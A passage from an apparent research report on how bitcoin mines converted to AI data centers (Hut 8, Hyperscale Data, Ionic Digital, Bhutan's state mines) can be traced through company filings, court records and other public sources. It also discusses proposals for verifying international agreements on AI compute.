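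Hut 8 controls American Bitcoin, but American Bitcoin has its own public shareholders and must file its own reports. The Vega site holds 53% of American Bitcoin's computing power, so a contract that could empty the site is plainly material to the company. To explain what it might be paid, American Bitcoin had to list the sites and their prices. Hut 8, with $7.2 billion of new rent to announce, could describe the same change without naming the site.

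The two companies share executives, so their filings are not independent evidence. Matching the filings is still useful because Hut 8 disclosed the incoming tenant's power needs and date, while American Bitcoin disclosed the outgoing miner's sites and deadline.

If American Bitcoin had been an unlisted subsidiary, most of this evidence would not have been public. Hut 8 already removes American Bitcoin's hosting payments from its consolidated accounts, as companies do with transactions inside a group, and would treat the buyout payments the same way. Outsiders would have had only Hut 8's lease announcement, its list of sites and its earlier descriptions of Vega. From these they might have judged Vega the most likely site, but they could not have ruled out King Mountain or West Texas with much confidence.

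The outsider would also have missed the deadline for mining to stop, the end of mining at Alpha under Hut 8's arrangements, and Hut 8's option to clear three more sites. The option may be the most useful of these details, because it shows where Hut 8 could put the additional AI space allowed for in the lease. A removal notice for Salt Creek or Medicine Hat would be an early sign of another conversion, even before Hut 8 announced a tenant.

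If the miner had been a private company outside the group, it would have left a little more evidence, but later. Vega's first customer was Bitmain, a private company that had machines there under a hosting contract before American Bitcoin bought them. Hut 8 expected that contract to bring in $110 million to $120 million a year, so ending it might have required an 8-K. If Hut 8 had judged the termination immaterial, the first sign could have been an unexplained cost in its annual report, published weeks after the machines were removed.

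## Hyperscale Data in Michigan: an announced conversion that is not yet financed

Hut 8 began clearing its Vega mine at about the time it signed a $7.2 billion AI lease. Hyperscale Data, a much smaller listed company, emptied its Michigan mine for an AI customer before it had the money to finish the new halls.

Hyperscale Data, formerly Ault Alliance, is a Las Vegas company whose businesses include crane rental, hotels, defense equipment and lending. Its 617,000-square-foot campus in Dowagiac, Michigan, had about 28 MW of bitcoin mining in June 2026. The company switched off the miners on 1 September to make room for a California neocloud, which it has not named in its press releases, that had contracted for 20 MW of critical IT capacity. In late November it still had no AI capacity running at the site, and in its latest quarterly report it disclosed substantial doubt that it could stay in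 business.

### Taking the headline value apart

Hyperscale Data (2026) announced the contract on 24 June and valued it at more than $1.2 billion, which could rise to over $3.0 billion. Both figures depend on choices the customer has not yet made.

| Figure | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| About $0.5 billion to $0.6 billion (an estimate) | The company delivers 20 MW and the customer stays for the initial ten years |
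| $1.2 billion | The customer also uses both of its five-year extension options |
| $3.0 billion | The customer also takes another 32 MW within two years and keeps it through both extensions |
| No value given | The company expands the site to 340 MW and finds customers for the rest |

The company gave no value for the initial ten years when it announced the contract or when it described the terms again in November. If the customer paid the same amount every year, the first ten years would bring in $600 million, half of the $1.2 billion total. If the price rose by 3% a year, as Hut 8's new rent does, they would bring in about $510 million. Press coverage sometimes left out that the total depends on the contract being extended. For example, the summary of Asianet Newsable's *Why GPUS Stock Is Rallying* attached the $1.2 billion to the ten-year term, although the article mentioned the extensions.

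The price is also high. A total of $1.2 billion over 20 years for 20 MW is $3.0 million per megawatt per year, about twice the rate CoreWeave agreed to pay Core Scientific. The figure may include electricity or services that other landlords leave out of their contract values. A small customer in a hurry might also pay more.

The $3.0 billion became less certain between June and November. In June, Hyperscale Data described the extra 32 MW as an "option" that the customer could exercise. In its third-quarter results, Hyperscale Data (2026) called it a "right of first offer". An option normally lets the customer insist on the space at agreed terms, whereas a right of first offer normally obliges the owner only to offer the space to that customer first, often at a price still to be settled. If the November wording is accurate, the $3.0 billion depends on a price that the two sides may not have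 agreed.

No contract covers the largest capacity figure. The company put the site's potential at more than 300 MW in June, and on 23 November Hyperscale Data (2026) wrote of a "potential 340 MW of total site power". The campus was running on about 30 MW in June. At the 1.25 ratio from TeraWulf's first Fluidstack leases, the customer's 20 MW would need about 25 MW, nearly all the power the site has. The full 52 MW would need about 65 MW, so the $3.0 billion also depends on new power.

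Hyperscale Data stated in June that 52 MW would use about 17% of the eventual 300 MW. This obscured the difference between critical IT capacity and total site power by dividing the first by the second. At 1.25 MW of site power per MW of critical IT capacity, the share would be about 22%.

### What came of earlier announcements

Hyperscale Data described itself as an AI data center company "anchored by Bitcoin" in 2025, according to Quartr's *Hyperscale Data (GPUS) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2025). In November 2026, its executive chairman, Milton Ault, called the Michigan halls under construction "our initial AI capacity". The company had used the AI label for at least a year without having much AI computing to sell.

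| Date | What the company announced | What had happened by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | A $100 million bitcoin reserve, funded partly by selling data center assets in Montana | It had sold all its bitcoin and was still mining in Montana |
| Late 2025 | A plan to dispose of other businesses and focus on AI and bitcoin in 2026 | It expected to separate the other businesses in 2027 |
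| 15 June 2026 | The first 10 MW within 90 days of signing, and 10 MW more 90 days later | It was aiming for December 2026 and the end of March 2027 |
| 24 June 2026 | Possibly some mining in Michigan during the transition | It had stopped all mining there on 1 September |

The June schedule came from two releases. Before signing, Hyperscale Data (2026) expected the first 10 MW to be running within 90 days of an agreement, which would have meant 22 September. After signing, it forecast all 20 MW for the fourth quarter, and chief executive William Horne said revenue might begin "as soon as late September". Switching off the miners on 1 September would then have left the site without income for a few weeks, but on the present schedule the gap is at least three months.

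Each half of the project has been delayed by about three months, yet the company wrote in November that it "remains on track" for December. As with TeraWulf's CB-5 building, a reader had to compare the releases to see the delay.

Hyperscale Data's filings from before 2025 are harder to trace because the company changed its name. Some databases still use the old name. For example, one copy of the company's 10-Q is titled *Ault Alliance(AULT)* (2025). EDGAR keeps a company's filings together under one number (896493 for Hyperscale Data), so searching by number is safer than searching by name.

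### The missing money

In June, Hyperscale Data estimated that converting about 60,000 square feet for the first 20 MW would cost between $100 million and $120 million. In its third-quarter 10-Q, it put the total at $122.1 million, according to CoinLab's *Hyperscale warns of funding gap with $74.8M AI spending ahead* (2026). It had paid about $47.3 million by the end of October and expected to pay the other $74.8 million between November and March.

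Hyperscale Data held $17.3 million of unrestricted cash on 30 September. CryptoPotato's *From Bitcoin to AI* reports that it had $231 million of current liabilities, meaning debts and other obligations due within a year. That was about 86% of everything it owed. Some of those obligations may never require cash, since holders of convertible notes can take shares instead, but the company cannot count on that.

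Hyperscale Data has already sold its bitcoin, about 1,113 coins for roughly $74.4 million between late July and early November. It announced the last sale on 10 November and gave debt reduction and the Michigan site as the reasons (Hyperscale Data, 2026). The proceeds almost equal the remaining construction bill but do not cover it, because the company used part of the money to repay debt. *Hyperscale Data Aktie* reports that the company raised about $43 million from bitcoin in August and cut its debt by around $30 million.

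Hyperscale Data's new borrowing has added little cash. After the quarter ended, the company raised $15.0 million by selling convertible notes and repaid $12.8 million of older ones, leaving $2.2 million before fees. Adding that and the $16 million from the last bitcoin sale to September's cash gives about $35.5 million, less than half of the remaining construction cost. This total does not subtract October's spending, other debt payments or operating losses, which were $19.4 million in the third quarter alone.

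In September, Hyperscale Data (2026) announced that it had invested more than $70 million in the Michigan facility and the subsidiary that runs it. Six weeks later, the company had paid only $47.3 million towards the AI project. The larger figure probably includes earlier spending on the property and the mine, so it could make the AI halls seem further along than they are.

### The company's warning and its plans

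US accounting rules require managers to assess whether a company can meet its obligations for the next year. If they have substantial doubt, they must disclose it in a going-concern warning. Plans to raise money can remove the doubt only if the managers will probably be able to carry them out and the money would be enough.

Hyperscale Data failed that test twice in 2026. In the 10-Q it filed on 19 August, it wrote that its plans relied on financing and other actions partly outside its control, so the doubt "has not been alleviated" (quoted in Equibles' *GPUS · Hyperscale Data, Inc. · Financials*). It shut the Michigan mine 13 days later. In November it repeated the warning and added that its cash and available funding would not cover its needs over the following 12 months.

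A company can survive a going-concern warning. Hyperscale Data overcame similar doubts in 2025 by raising capital and converting debt, according to Quartr. Its assets exceeded its liabilities by $125.3 million at the end of September 2026. But it needs cash quickly, and assets such as cranes and hotels are slow to sell.

According to CoinLab's summary, the managers plan to raise capital, borrow, use cash from operations and sell assets. On 28 October, Hyperscale Data (2026) hired Newmark, a commercial property firm, to arrange long-term debt for the Michigan site. It had closed the mine almost two months before it announced this search for its main loan.

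Selling shares would be a difficult way to raise money. The company had suspended its program for selling new shares gradually on the stock exchange, and its share price had fallen more than 79% in 2026 by early November, according to Asianet Newsable's *Hyperscale Data Sells Last Bitcoin, Abandons $100M BTC Treasury Plan*. The average number of shares had risen from 8.1 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 158.5 million a year later. Quartr's *Hyperscale Data* (2026) lists two relevant proposals for the December shareholder meeting. One would allow the company to issue shares for its convertible notes, and the other would permit a reverse split, which merges existing shares to raise the price of each but brings in no money.

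Core Scientific's delays were on a project that CoreWeave was largely paying for. Hyperscale Data's customer may be contributing too, but Hyperscale Data mentioned no advance payment or backstop in its June announcement.

### Mining has stopped, a contract exists, an AI data center will operate

Press coverage tends to run these claims together, but the evidence for each is different.

Hyperscale Data's strongest claim is that mining in Michigan has stopped. The company gave an exact date in its results, and a false statement about a past event would expose it to a fraud claim. Its fourth-quarter accounts will provide a partial check, since mining revenue should fall sharply, though not to zero because the company still mines in Montana. In its standard description, the company called itself an AI data center company "anchored by Bitcoin" on 17 September, but it had dropped that phrase by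 28 October. This change could reflect the sale of its bitcoin as well as the closure of the mine, so it adds little evidence about Michigan.

Even so, the end of mining does not show that AI computers will follow. A miner with thin margins might shut a site even without plans for AI, and Hyperscale Data could perhaps resume mining at this one if it still has the machines and the power supply.

There is good evidence that a contract exists, because the company has stated that its subsidiary signed one and has described its terms twice. Much less is known about how strong the contract is. The customer is a neocloud of unknown size, and the contract is worth much less if the customer cannot pay. The company also wrote in November that the $1.2 billion assumes it "meets its obligations under the agreement". If the company delivers late, the customer may have a right to compensation or to cancel,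 but the press releases give no cancellation terms.

The best source is the contract itself, which should be on EDGAR by now if Hyperscale Data treated it as material. The clauses on delivery deadlines and termination rights would be the most useful, although the company may have redacted them.

It is only a forecast that an AI data center will operate at Dowagiac. The $47.3 million spent on construction makes the forecast more credible, since few companies spend that much on a project they do not mean to finish. But the halls need another $74.8 million, and their owner has stated in a filing that it does not have enough money for the coming year. Until there is evidence of delivery, an outsider should record Dowagiac as a closed mine with an AI contract and no AI capacity.

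### Why a wrong forecast carries little penalty

Hyperscale Data ended its June announcement with a notice that it contained forward-looking statements under Section 27A of the Securities Act and Section 21E of the Securities Exchange Act. Congress added those sections in 1995, partly because companies feared that shareholders would sue whenever a forecast proved wrong. If any missed date could lead to a costly lawsuit, managers would have good reason not to publish dates, and investors would know less.

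The law protects a company from private lawsuits over a forecast if the company identifies the statement as a forecast and adds "meaningful" cautions about the important factors that could make it wrong. Even if the cautions are poor, investors generally have to prove that the people responsible actually knew the forecast was false. The SEC can still bring a case, and the protection does not cover past or present facts, financial statements prepared under US accounting rules, or forecasts in an initial public offering.

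Hyperscale Data's December delivery date and $1.2 billion figure are forecasts, but the protection does not cover the signing of the contract or the end of mining, which are facts. "Remains on track" is harder to classify because it describes both the project's present state and its future, and courts have not always treated such statements the same way. A manager who told investors that December was on track while knowing that a critical piece of equipment would arrive in February could not safely rely on the protection.

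In its June release, Hyperscale Data warned that the site's long-term expansion towards 300 MW depended on financing, approvals and utility agreements, and that "there can be no assurance" of it. For the first 20 MW, the part that is now short of money, the company offered only the general notice at the end, which cited "various factors" and referred readers to its SEC filings. A court might consider those filings part of the caution, but someone reading only the press release would not have learned that the first halls lacked funding.

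In the November results, the company attached the caution to the right forecast, writing that the schedule for the first 20 MW "remains subject to financing availability", as well as to construction, equipment and the customer's requirements. This wording protects the company better than the June notice did and gives readers more information. The going-concern warning in the August 10-Q was even clearer, and anyone who read it would have known about the funding shortage before the miners were shut off.

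If Newmark finds a lender, Hyperscale Data will probably have to report the loan in an 8-K. A signed loan large enough to cover the remaining $74.8 million would be better evidence that the halls will open than another statement that they are on track.

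## Private and state-owned operators: Ionic Digital and Bhutan's mines

Hyperscale Data had to publish its going-concern warning because its shares trade in the United States. Ionic Digital's shares were not yet listed in October 2025, so it had no such duty when it leased an AI company a mining site with about eight times as much power. Bhutan's sovereign fund, which is not listed on any stock exchange, mined bitcoin for about four years before the public learned of it.

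### Ionic Digital before the lease

Ionic Digital took over the mines of Celsius, a crypto lender that froze its customers' accounts in June 2022 and filed for bankruptcy a month later. Celsius's creditors received about 37 million shares in Ionic, according to CNA's *Bitcoin miner and AI firm Ionic Digital files for Nasdaq direct listing*. Ionic began operating on 1 February 2024 and planned to list its shares within a year.

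Ionic Digital's *Registration Statement on Form 10* (2024), filed to prepare for the company's listing and amended on 30 April of that year, is the first public record of its main site, and an unusually good one for a private company. It lists the Cedarvale site in Ward County, West Texas, with 215 MW of approved capacity and a design maximum of 240 MW. Mining had begun there in April with 5.4 MW. Ionic wrote that it expected the site's "sole purpose" to be bitcoin mining.

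Ionic's auditor withdrew, and without one the company could not update its SEC filings, DL News reported. A listed company has four business days to report that its auditor has left. In Figure Markets' *Rebuttal to Ionic Digital's FAQ*, dissident shareholders accused Ionic's board of waiting six months to disclose the departure. Figure Markets had its own proposals for the company, so this is one side's account, and Ionic faced no SEC deadline that could have settled the dispute.

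Ionic kept publishing some figures voluntarily. In October 2024 it hired a new auditor and reported that it had used 319 MW in September, according to The Energy Mag's *Ionic Digital Revives IPO Plan with New Auditor, Reports Bitcoin Holding* (2024). That total must have included machines that Ionic kept in other companies' buildings, because its own sites did not reach about 321 MW of capacity until the last Cedarvale building opened in January 2025. The figure therefore doesn't show that Cedarvale was nearly full in September.

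### The lease and who disclosed what

On 15 October 2025 Ionic Digital (2025) announced that it had leased its Cedarvale site, in the town of Barstow, to the British neocloud Nscale. The same day, Nscale (2025) announced that it would install about 104,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for Microsoft on a Texas campus of about 240 MW, starting in the third quarter of 2026.

Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Cuts Fourth Nscale Deal With Texas AI Data Center* (2025) noted that Nscale had not named the location. But Nscale had named Ionic as its landlord, and Ionic named the town. The Energy Mag's *Nscale Wins $14B Microsoft AI Deal, Secures Texas Site via Lease* (2025) combined these details to identify the site, landlord, tenant, end user and chip count. Neither TeraWulf nor Riot, both listed companies, disclosed all five when announcing its leases. Even without Ionic's announcement, the 240 MW would have pointed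 to Cedarvale, since the 2024 filing gave the same design maximum for that site and Ionic's other sites are far smaller.

By a rough calculation from the chip count, Nscale's order would use nearly all of Cedarvale's 234 MW. Nvidia fits 72 of these chips in a rack, so 104,000 chips need about 1,440 racks. At 120 kilowatts each, the figure Hut 8 gave for Nvidia's Blackwell systems, the racks would draw about 173 MW. With TeraWulf's ratio of 1.25 for cooling and losses, the campus would need about 217 MW from the grid, and somewhat more if the newer racks draw more than 120 kilowatts.

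Ionic and Nscale are private companies and did not have to disclose any of this in a filing. They published it because both gained from doing so. Ionic was about to try again to list its shares, and Nscale could present a contract worth up to $14 billion with one of the world's largest companies.

### How late outsiders learned of it

Two weeks after the lease, Ionic sent the SEC a draft registration statement for its listing, according to The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Miner Ionic Digital Files Confidential S-1 for US IPO* (2025). US rules allow private review of such a draft if the company publishes it at least 15 days before the registration takes effect or before it starts marketing the shares. Ionic published its *Form S-1* (2026) on 29 June 2026, eight months after submitting the draft. The registration took effect on 20 July, according to Ionic Digital (2026), and trading began on 28 July.

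The S-1 gives dates for several steps, so the delays can be estimated. The table uses the latest date by which each fact was public. Ionic may have mentioned some of them earlier, which would make those delays shorter.

| Step | When it happened | Public no later than | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with the utility for up to 700 MW | 2021 | 15 October 2025 | More than four years |
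| Start of the search for a tenant | Early 2025 | 29 June 2026 | 15 to 18 months |
| End of mining at Cedarvale | By 19 December 2025 | 29 June 2026 | Six months |
| Lease extended by 89 MW | February 2026 | 29 June 2026 | Four to five months |
| Monthly rent begins | August 2026 | 19 August 2026 | Less than three weeks |

The lease is not in the table because calculating the delay before it became public requires the signing date, which a listed company would have to give in its 8-K. Ionic probably announced the lease soon after signing it, since Nscale made its first payment in November.

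Ionic's being unlisted made little difference to when outsiders learned that Cedarvale would host AI computers. The news came about seven to nine months after Ionic began looking for a tenant, but a listed miner does not have to report negotiations either. Riot's search for a tenant at Corsicana was public for longer only because Riot chose to talk about it.

Ionic's private status mattered more for later disclosures. If the company had been listed, it would probably have reported the extra 89 MW in an 8-K within days, and the end of mining in its annual report by about the end of March. Instead, its S-1 disclosed both in June, after Ionic had cleared the site and recorded lease revenue for half a year.

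The 2021 utility contract is the oldest fact in the table and the most useful for estimating Cedarvale's eventual size. It provides for expanding the site to 700 MW, according to the company's second-quarter results (Ionic Digital, 2026). Nscale's release had already mentioned 700 MW as a possibility. In its 2024 filing, Ionic had told investors that the site's maximum was 240 MW, about a third of that.

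The two accounts also differ on smaller points. In 2024 Ionic put the approved capacity at 215 MW, but in 2026 it wrote that ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, had approved 234 MW in 2022. It also changed the start date for operations from April 2024 to 2023. The company may be counting from when the substation was connected rather than from the first mining machines. The date could matter because Ionic argues that the site's existing connection helps its request for the other 466 MW.

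Ionic still needs ERCOT's approval for that power, and the utility must first finish two nearby projects. Nscale must take 89 MW of the power if it becomes available, and Ionic pays no penalty if the power is never approved or delivered. According to Ionic's prospectus, Nscale has also given Microsoft an option on further power from the second half of 2027.

### Rent before computers

Riot's Corsicana lease could bring in revenue before any computers arrive, and Ionic's accounts show that its own lease already has. Ionic's lease is worth about $1.95 billion over 126 months, according to its S-1, or $46.4 million a quarter if spread evenly. Ionic reported $44.0 million of leasing revenue for January to March 2026, about 95% of that quarterly amount, and about the same revenue for April to June.

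Nscale was still building in the first quarter, although the method that worked for Core Scientific would suggest that nearly all 234 MW had been delivered by then. Ionic had handed over the land and the substation, and US accounting rules let it start spreading the rent over the lease from that point. Monthly payments began only in August, around the time the first data center received power.

Ionic's leasing revenue places the handover at about 20 December 2025. The company recorded $5.8 million of leasing revenue that year, equal to twelve days' rent at the first-quarter 2026 rate of about $0.49 million a day. Ionic had removed its mining equipment by 19 December.

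On Ionic's balance sheet, total liabilities fell by $44.4 million in the first quarter of 2026, almost exactly the amount of its leasing revenue. This suggests that Nscale had paid in advance and Ionic was recognizing the payment as revenue, much as TeraWulf apparently did with Core42's deferred rent.

The lead time was about ten months if measured to the first monthly rent, close to the figures for Core Scientific and TeraWulf. The first revenue came after just over two months, but that interval shows only how fast Ionic could empty a mine. Nscale owes rent on the full 234 MW, although Ionic has reported only the first data center as energized.

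Electricity use is better evidence, at least that mining is ending. The S-1 gives the electricity used at Ionic's own and leased sites, which few miners publish so plainly. Those sites used 408 million kilowatt-hours in the first quarter of 2025 and 108 million a year later, so their average load fell from about 189 MW to 50 MW. The figure excludes Ionic's tenant, so it will not show when the tenant's chips start running.

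### How firm the plan to stop mining is

According to Protos, Ionic already intended to phase out bitcoin mining when it applied to list its shares. In its S-1, however, Ionic says only that it expects to wind down mining as it develops its remaining four sites, near Midland, for AI, and that it has set no timetable and made no commitment to stop. As of June, it had announced no AI tenant for those sites.

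Ionic's plans for its machines are firmer evidence, because they suggest the company does not expect to return to its old size. In early 2026 it owned about 120,600 machines and planned to run 28,100, keep 19,100 for spare parts, and sell or scrap the other 73,400. It also gave up a hosting arrangement in Oklahoma that had supplied about a third of its computing power.

The four Midland sites total 112 MW. In August, Ionic reported that it was working to convert all of that capacity while the mines kept running. As a listed company, it will now have to disclose its progress, so the sites should be easier to follow than Cedarvale was.

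### Where else to look for a private operator

In Ionic's case, the most detailed records come from the Celsius bankruptcy. Celsius's restructuring plan and disclosure statement are public, and a company in Chapter 11 also files monthly operating reports with the court. InsuranceNewsNet's *Ionic Digital Plans Public Listing Following Rebirth from Celsius Bankruptcy* reports that Celsius acquired Cedarvale, then undeveloped land, from Core Scientific for $14 million in September 2023, as part of a settlement of a dispute between the two bankrupt companies. These filings end when the company leaves bankruptcy, so they cover Cedarvale's power supply and early construction but not the lease.

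Filings by Ionic's listed partners could also help an outsider establish that a site existed. Hut 8 managed several of Ionic's mines at first, and Core Scientific had owned the land. Neither company had to report on Ionic's AI plans.

Private fundraising leaves a much thinner record. A US company that sells shares privately under the SEC's most common exemption must file a Form D within 15 days of the first sale. The form gives the issuer's name, address, executives and directors, the exemption used and the amount raised. It does not require a description of the project, so a miner could raise money for an AI hall without disclosing what the money was for. Ionic sold $400 million of preferred shares and warrants on 26 June 2026, but a Form D would have added nothing because Ionic published its S-1 three days later.

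Some unlisted companies have to file full reports. A US company with more than $10 million in assets generally has to register its shares with the SEC once 2,000 people hold them, or 500 who do not meet the agency's tests for wealth or expertise. The rule counts holders "of record," so a broker or trustee holding shares for thousands of owners can count as one holder. The rule may apply to miners that paid their creditors in shares.

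The tenant's home country may require more disclosure than the United States does. Nscale is British, although the tenant in the Cedarvale lease is a subsidiary, Nscale Ward County LLC. British private companies must file annual accounts at Companies House, the public register, and lenders usually register their claims on a company's assets there. Nscale's group accounts may show the lease commitment late and with little detail about the site.

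Local records cover both private and listed owners. The Texas register of construction projects that could help identify Hut 8's site also includes private builders' projects. Data centers that want the state's sales tax exemption must register with the comptroller, and the S-1 shows that Cedarvale has qualified status. Ionic wrote that it would take part in a "verification and audit process" run by ERCOT and the Texas utility regulator. That process gives officials information from unlisted operators, but they may not publish it by site. ERCOT has usually published totals for large customers seeking a connection, without naming them.

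### How Bhutan's mines came to light

Bhutan has a great deal of hydropower, and its sovereign fund, Druk Holding and Investments (DHI), owns the company that runs most of the country's power stations. A private miner needs a contract with a utility, which either side may disclose, but in Bhutan the fund was both the miner and the owner of the power company.

The first evidence came in April 2023, when *Forbes* reported that DHI appeared in the court records of two bankrupt crypto lenders, BlockFi and Celsius, the company whose mines became Ionic. BlockFi claimed that the fund had not fully repaid a loan of about $30 million. The records showed that a government fund was borrowing and moving cryptocurrency, but not that it was mining.

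DHI confirmed the mining within weeks. It told a Bhutanese newspaper that it had started when bitcoin cost about $5,000, which suggests 2019. The first public confirmation therefore came about four years after mining began, and would presumably have come later if the two lenders had survived.

Bitdeer, a Singapore-based miner, listed on Nasdaq in April 2023. In May it announced a partnership with DHI and a plan to raise up to $500 million for mining in Bhutan. It later reported its own Bhutanese sites by name and size, with 100 MW at Gedu and a project of about 500 MW at Jigmeling. At the time, Bitdeer reported on Form 6-K, which has no four-day deadline, but it still published monthly updates.

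Bitdeer's reports covered the sites it was building but not those DHI had already built. *Forbes* found those sites and in August 2023 published satellite images of what it identified as four state mines, one of them on land set aside for an abandoned education complex. Mines are fairly easy to recognise from above by their long sheds, rows of cooling equipment and new power lines. The journalists also had reason to search, because the court records and Bitdeer's announcement had already established that Bhutan was mining.

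Bhutan's mining was also visible in economic statistics. The country's economy is so small that imports of mining machines affected its trade deficit and foreign reserves, and the IMF and the World Bank both discussed this in their reports on the country. Imports on the same scale would be too small to notice in the totals for the United States or China.

Bitcoin's ledger is public, so investigators can trace coins from the addresses where miners receive them. In September 2024 the analysis firm Arkham used such tracing to link addresses holding about 13,000 bitcoin to Bhutan's government. AI computing leaves no comparable public record. If Bhutan converted a mine, outsiders would lose one of their best sources on it, although a drop in newly mined coins might show that something had changed.

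### Has any Bhutanese mine moved to AI?

No conversion of a Bhutanese mine to AI is documented. Protos mentions several AI leases announced by Bitdeer but connects none of them to Bhutan. The conversions Bitdeer had announced by the end of 2025 were in Norway and the United States.

The silence is fairly good evidence that there is no major AI lease at Gedu or Jigmeling, because such a lease would be good news for Bitdeer's shareholders and the company has promoted similar deals elsewhere. It is weak evidence about the state's own mines, since DHI kept quiet about the mines themselves for years.

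Bhutan's seasonal power supply is another reason to expect mining to last longer there. Its rivers produce far more electricity in the summer monsoon than in winter, when the country imports power from India. A miner can switch off for the winter, but an AI tenant would want power all year, so DHI would have to import electricity, build storage or keep some of its summer surplus for mining. A small AI hall on an old mining site would avoid most of this problem, and it would be the hardest kind of conversion to detect from outside.

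### Pakistan, Russia, China and the Gulf

Other governments' documented plans mostly give only national totals. In May 2025 Pakistan's finance ministry announced that it would allocate 2,000 MW to bitcoin mining and AI data centers in a first phase. This power is for new users, so the allocation is not evidence of a conversion. The announcement did not divide the total between the two uses or list the sites. A mining site built under the plan could later switch to AI computers without changing the published total, and outside observers would have no original site list for comparison.

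Russia requires more reporting, but not to the public. Since November 2024, companies that mine have had to join a register kept by the Federal Tax Service and report the coins they produce. The tax authority could tell from a fall in declared output that a mine had stopped, but not what had replaced the machines. Investors and foreign governments do not receive the reports.

China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, so an operator that kept mining and later switched to AI would have to admit to mining after the ban to describe the switch as a conversion. Chinese companies may well have reused the buildings and power connections of former mines since then, but they could describe these sites simply as new computing centers.

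In May 2023 Marathon Digital, a US-listed miner now called MARA, announced a joint venture with Zero Two, an Abu Dhabi company, to build two mining sites with a total capacity of 250 MW. Marathon owned only 20% of the venture, but its reports to US investors gave the capacity and location of the sites, which its partner had no duty to disclose. These were mining sites, so the announcement is not evidence of a move to AI. If Marathon sold its stake before a conversion, its partner would not have to continue the reports, and they could stop, as they may for TeraWulf's former venture at Abernathy.

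### Why the gaps differ

Four causes explain most of these gaps, and some sites have more than one.

| Cause | Example | What outsiders missed | What they could still find |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to file | Ionic before July 2026 | The extra 89 MW and the date mining ended, possibly for months | Press releases, court papers, the tenant's statements |
| Foreign listing with lighter duties | Bitdeer in Bhutan | Any guarantee of prompt news about a site | Monthly updates that Bitdeer chose to publish |
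| Deal too small to be material | Microsoft's contract with Nscale | Site-level detail in Microsoft's own reports | Nscale's announcement and Ionic's prospectus |
| State owner that can withhold | DHI's own mines | The mines' existence, for about four years | Lenders' court records, satellite images, trade statistics |

Ionic's listing removed the first cause, because the company now files the same reports as Core Scientific. If the next amendment to its lease is material, it should appear in a filing within days. Microsoft is also listed, but its accounts generally show commitments of this kind only as totals. Stricter US filing rules would not reach DHI unless it worked with a company that sells shares to US investors.

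Private operators usually disclose the missing information when they need outside money. Ionic made its fullest disclosures in 2024 and 2026, when it was preparing to list. A state owner with its own power supply and capital may never need outside money, although DHI did borrow from foreign lenders, which is how its name came up in an American court.

### How much mining listed companies account for

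Ionic wrote in its S-1 that its competitors include "sovereign nation-states" and that transparency across the industry "remains limited." The best-known estimate of listed miners' share of the bitcoin network's computing power comes from JPMorgan's analysts, who put the US-listed miners they track, a little over a dozen companies, at roughly 30% in the first half of 2025. They add up the computing power the companies report and divide it by an estimate for the whole network, which anyone can calculate from the mining difficulty and the rate at which miners find new blocks.

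The other 70% or so includes some operators that disclose information, such as companies listed on other exchanges, listed companies outside the bank's group, and private firms like Ionic that published figures voluntarily. It also includes DHI and most operators in Russia and China, and nobody has a complete list of their sites.

The share of electricity would be more useful than the share of computing power for finding possible AI sites, and the two can differ widely. In September 2024 Ionic used about 34 MW for each exahash per second. The newer machines at Hut 8's Vega site need about 14 MW of the site's capacity for the same output. An owner with old machines therefore controls about two and a half times as much power as its share of computing power suggests. If unlisted operators tend to have older machines, which seems likely but is hard to check, they hold more than 70% of the power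 used for mining.

The 30% figure also becomes less informative about AI each year, because a listed miner that converts a site loses mining share but still controls the power. Had Ionic listed in 2024, when it was running 319 MW of machines, it would have added to the listed share of mining. By the time it listed in July 2026, it had leased most of its power to an AI company, and its deployed mining capacity had fallen to about 87 MW.

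## Checking a state's declaration of AI sites against company filings

No international agreement in force requires a government to declare its AI sites. The best-known AI treaty, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The closest existing requirement is a European Union rule for companies. Operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use every year to a common database, but the public version gives only totals.

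Checking declarations against filings is therefore still a proposal. How well it would work depends on what states would have to declare and who else has a list of the same sites.

### What researchers would have states declare

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by RAND researchers, proposes requiring organizations to report confidentially which large AI clusters they own and how they use them. The reports would cover model weights, training data and code. A verifier would then check that the declared uses follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. An undeclared use could run on a declared cluster or a hidden one. Company filings can help only with finding hidden clusters, because a landlord does not report what its tenant's computers do.

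A cluster is "large-scale" in this scheme if it has the computing power of thousands of high-end AI chips, though the paper also suggests that a limit in the hundreds of thousands may be more practical. The choice of limit could determine whether leaving a former mine out of the declaration is a breach. If each chip needs about 2.1 kilowatts from the grid, as in the Cedarvale figures, a limit of 5,000 chips would cover any site above about 10 MW, including the 20 MW of AI halls that Hyperscale Data plans in Michigan. A limit of 100,000 chips would exempt everything below about 210 MW, including the Michigan halls and the space TeraWulf had delivered to Fluidstack by September 2026. Ionic's Cedarvale site, with about 104,000 chips on order, would be just over that limit.

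*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that states report where their AI chips are, and that inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. New chips would be tracked from the factory. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centers, which are hard to find and may matter less as developers learn to spread one training run over many sites. The supply chain is easier to watch because very few companies make the chips. Filings would have a smaller role in this approach, since the chips normally belong to the tenant, but inspectors could use them to decide which buildings to visit.

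*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, five of which need no cooperation from the country under suspicion: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The paper uses "financial intelligence" to mean data that only governments can demand, such as banks' reports of unusually large payments for AI hardware. A state could evade this method by buying through shell companies. Securities filings also need no cooperation, but they are not among the ten.

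Baker and colleagues treat open sources, satellite images, suppliers' public statements and financial audits as supplements, because a determined state could get around them or because they cover too little. They argue that these methods are still useful because evading one can create evidence elsewhere. For example, a state that hides a data center under water may need one of the few firms that know how to build one, and that firm's staff could talk. Company filings also belong among these supplements. To keep a conversion out of US filings, a state would have to find a landlord, a builder and lenders that do not file.

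### The federal survey of miners

The United States nearly had a register of bitcoin mines in 2024. On 24 January the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical arm of the Department of Energy, asked the White House budget office for emergency approval of a survey of miners, Form EIA-862. The office approved it within days, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2024). Rowe (2024) reported in *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey* that the survey covered 82 companies. Their answers were due on the last Friday of each month, starting on 23 February.

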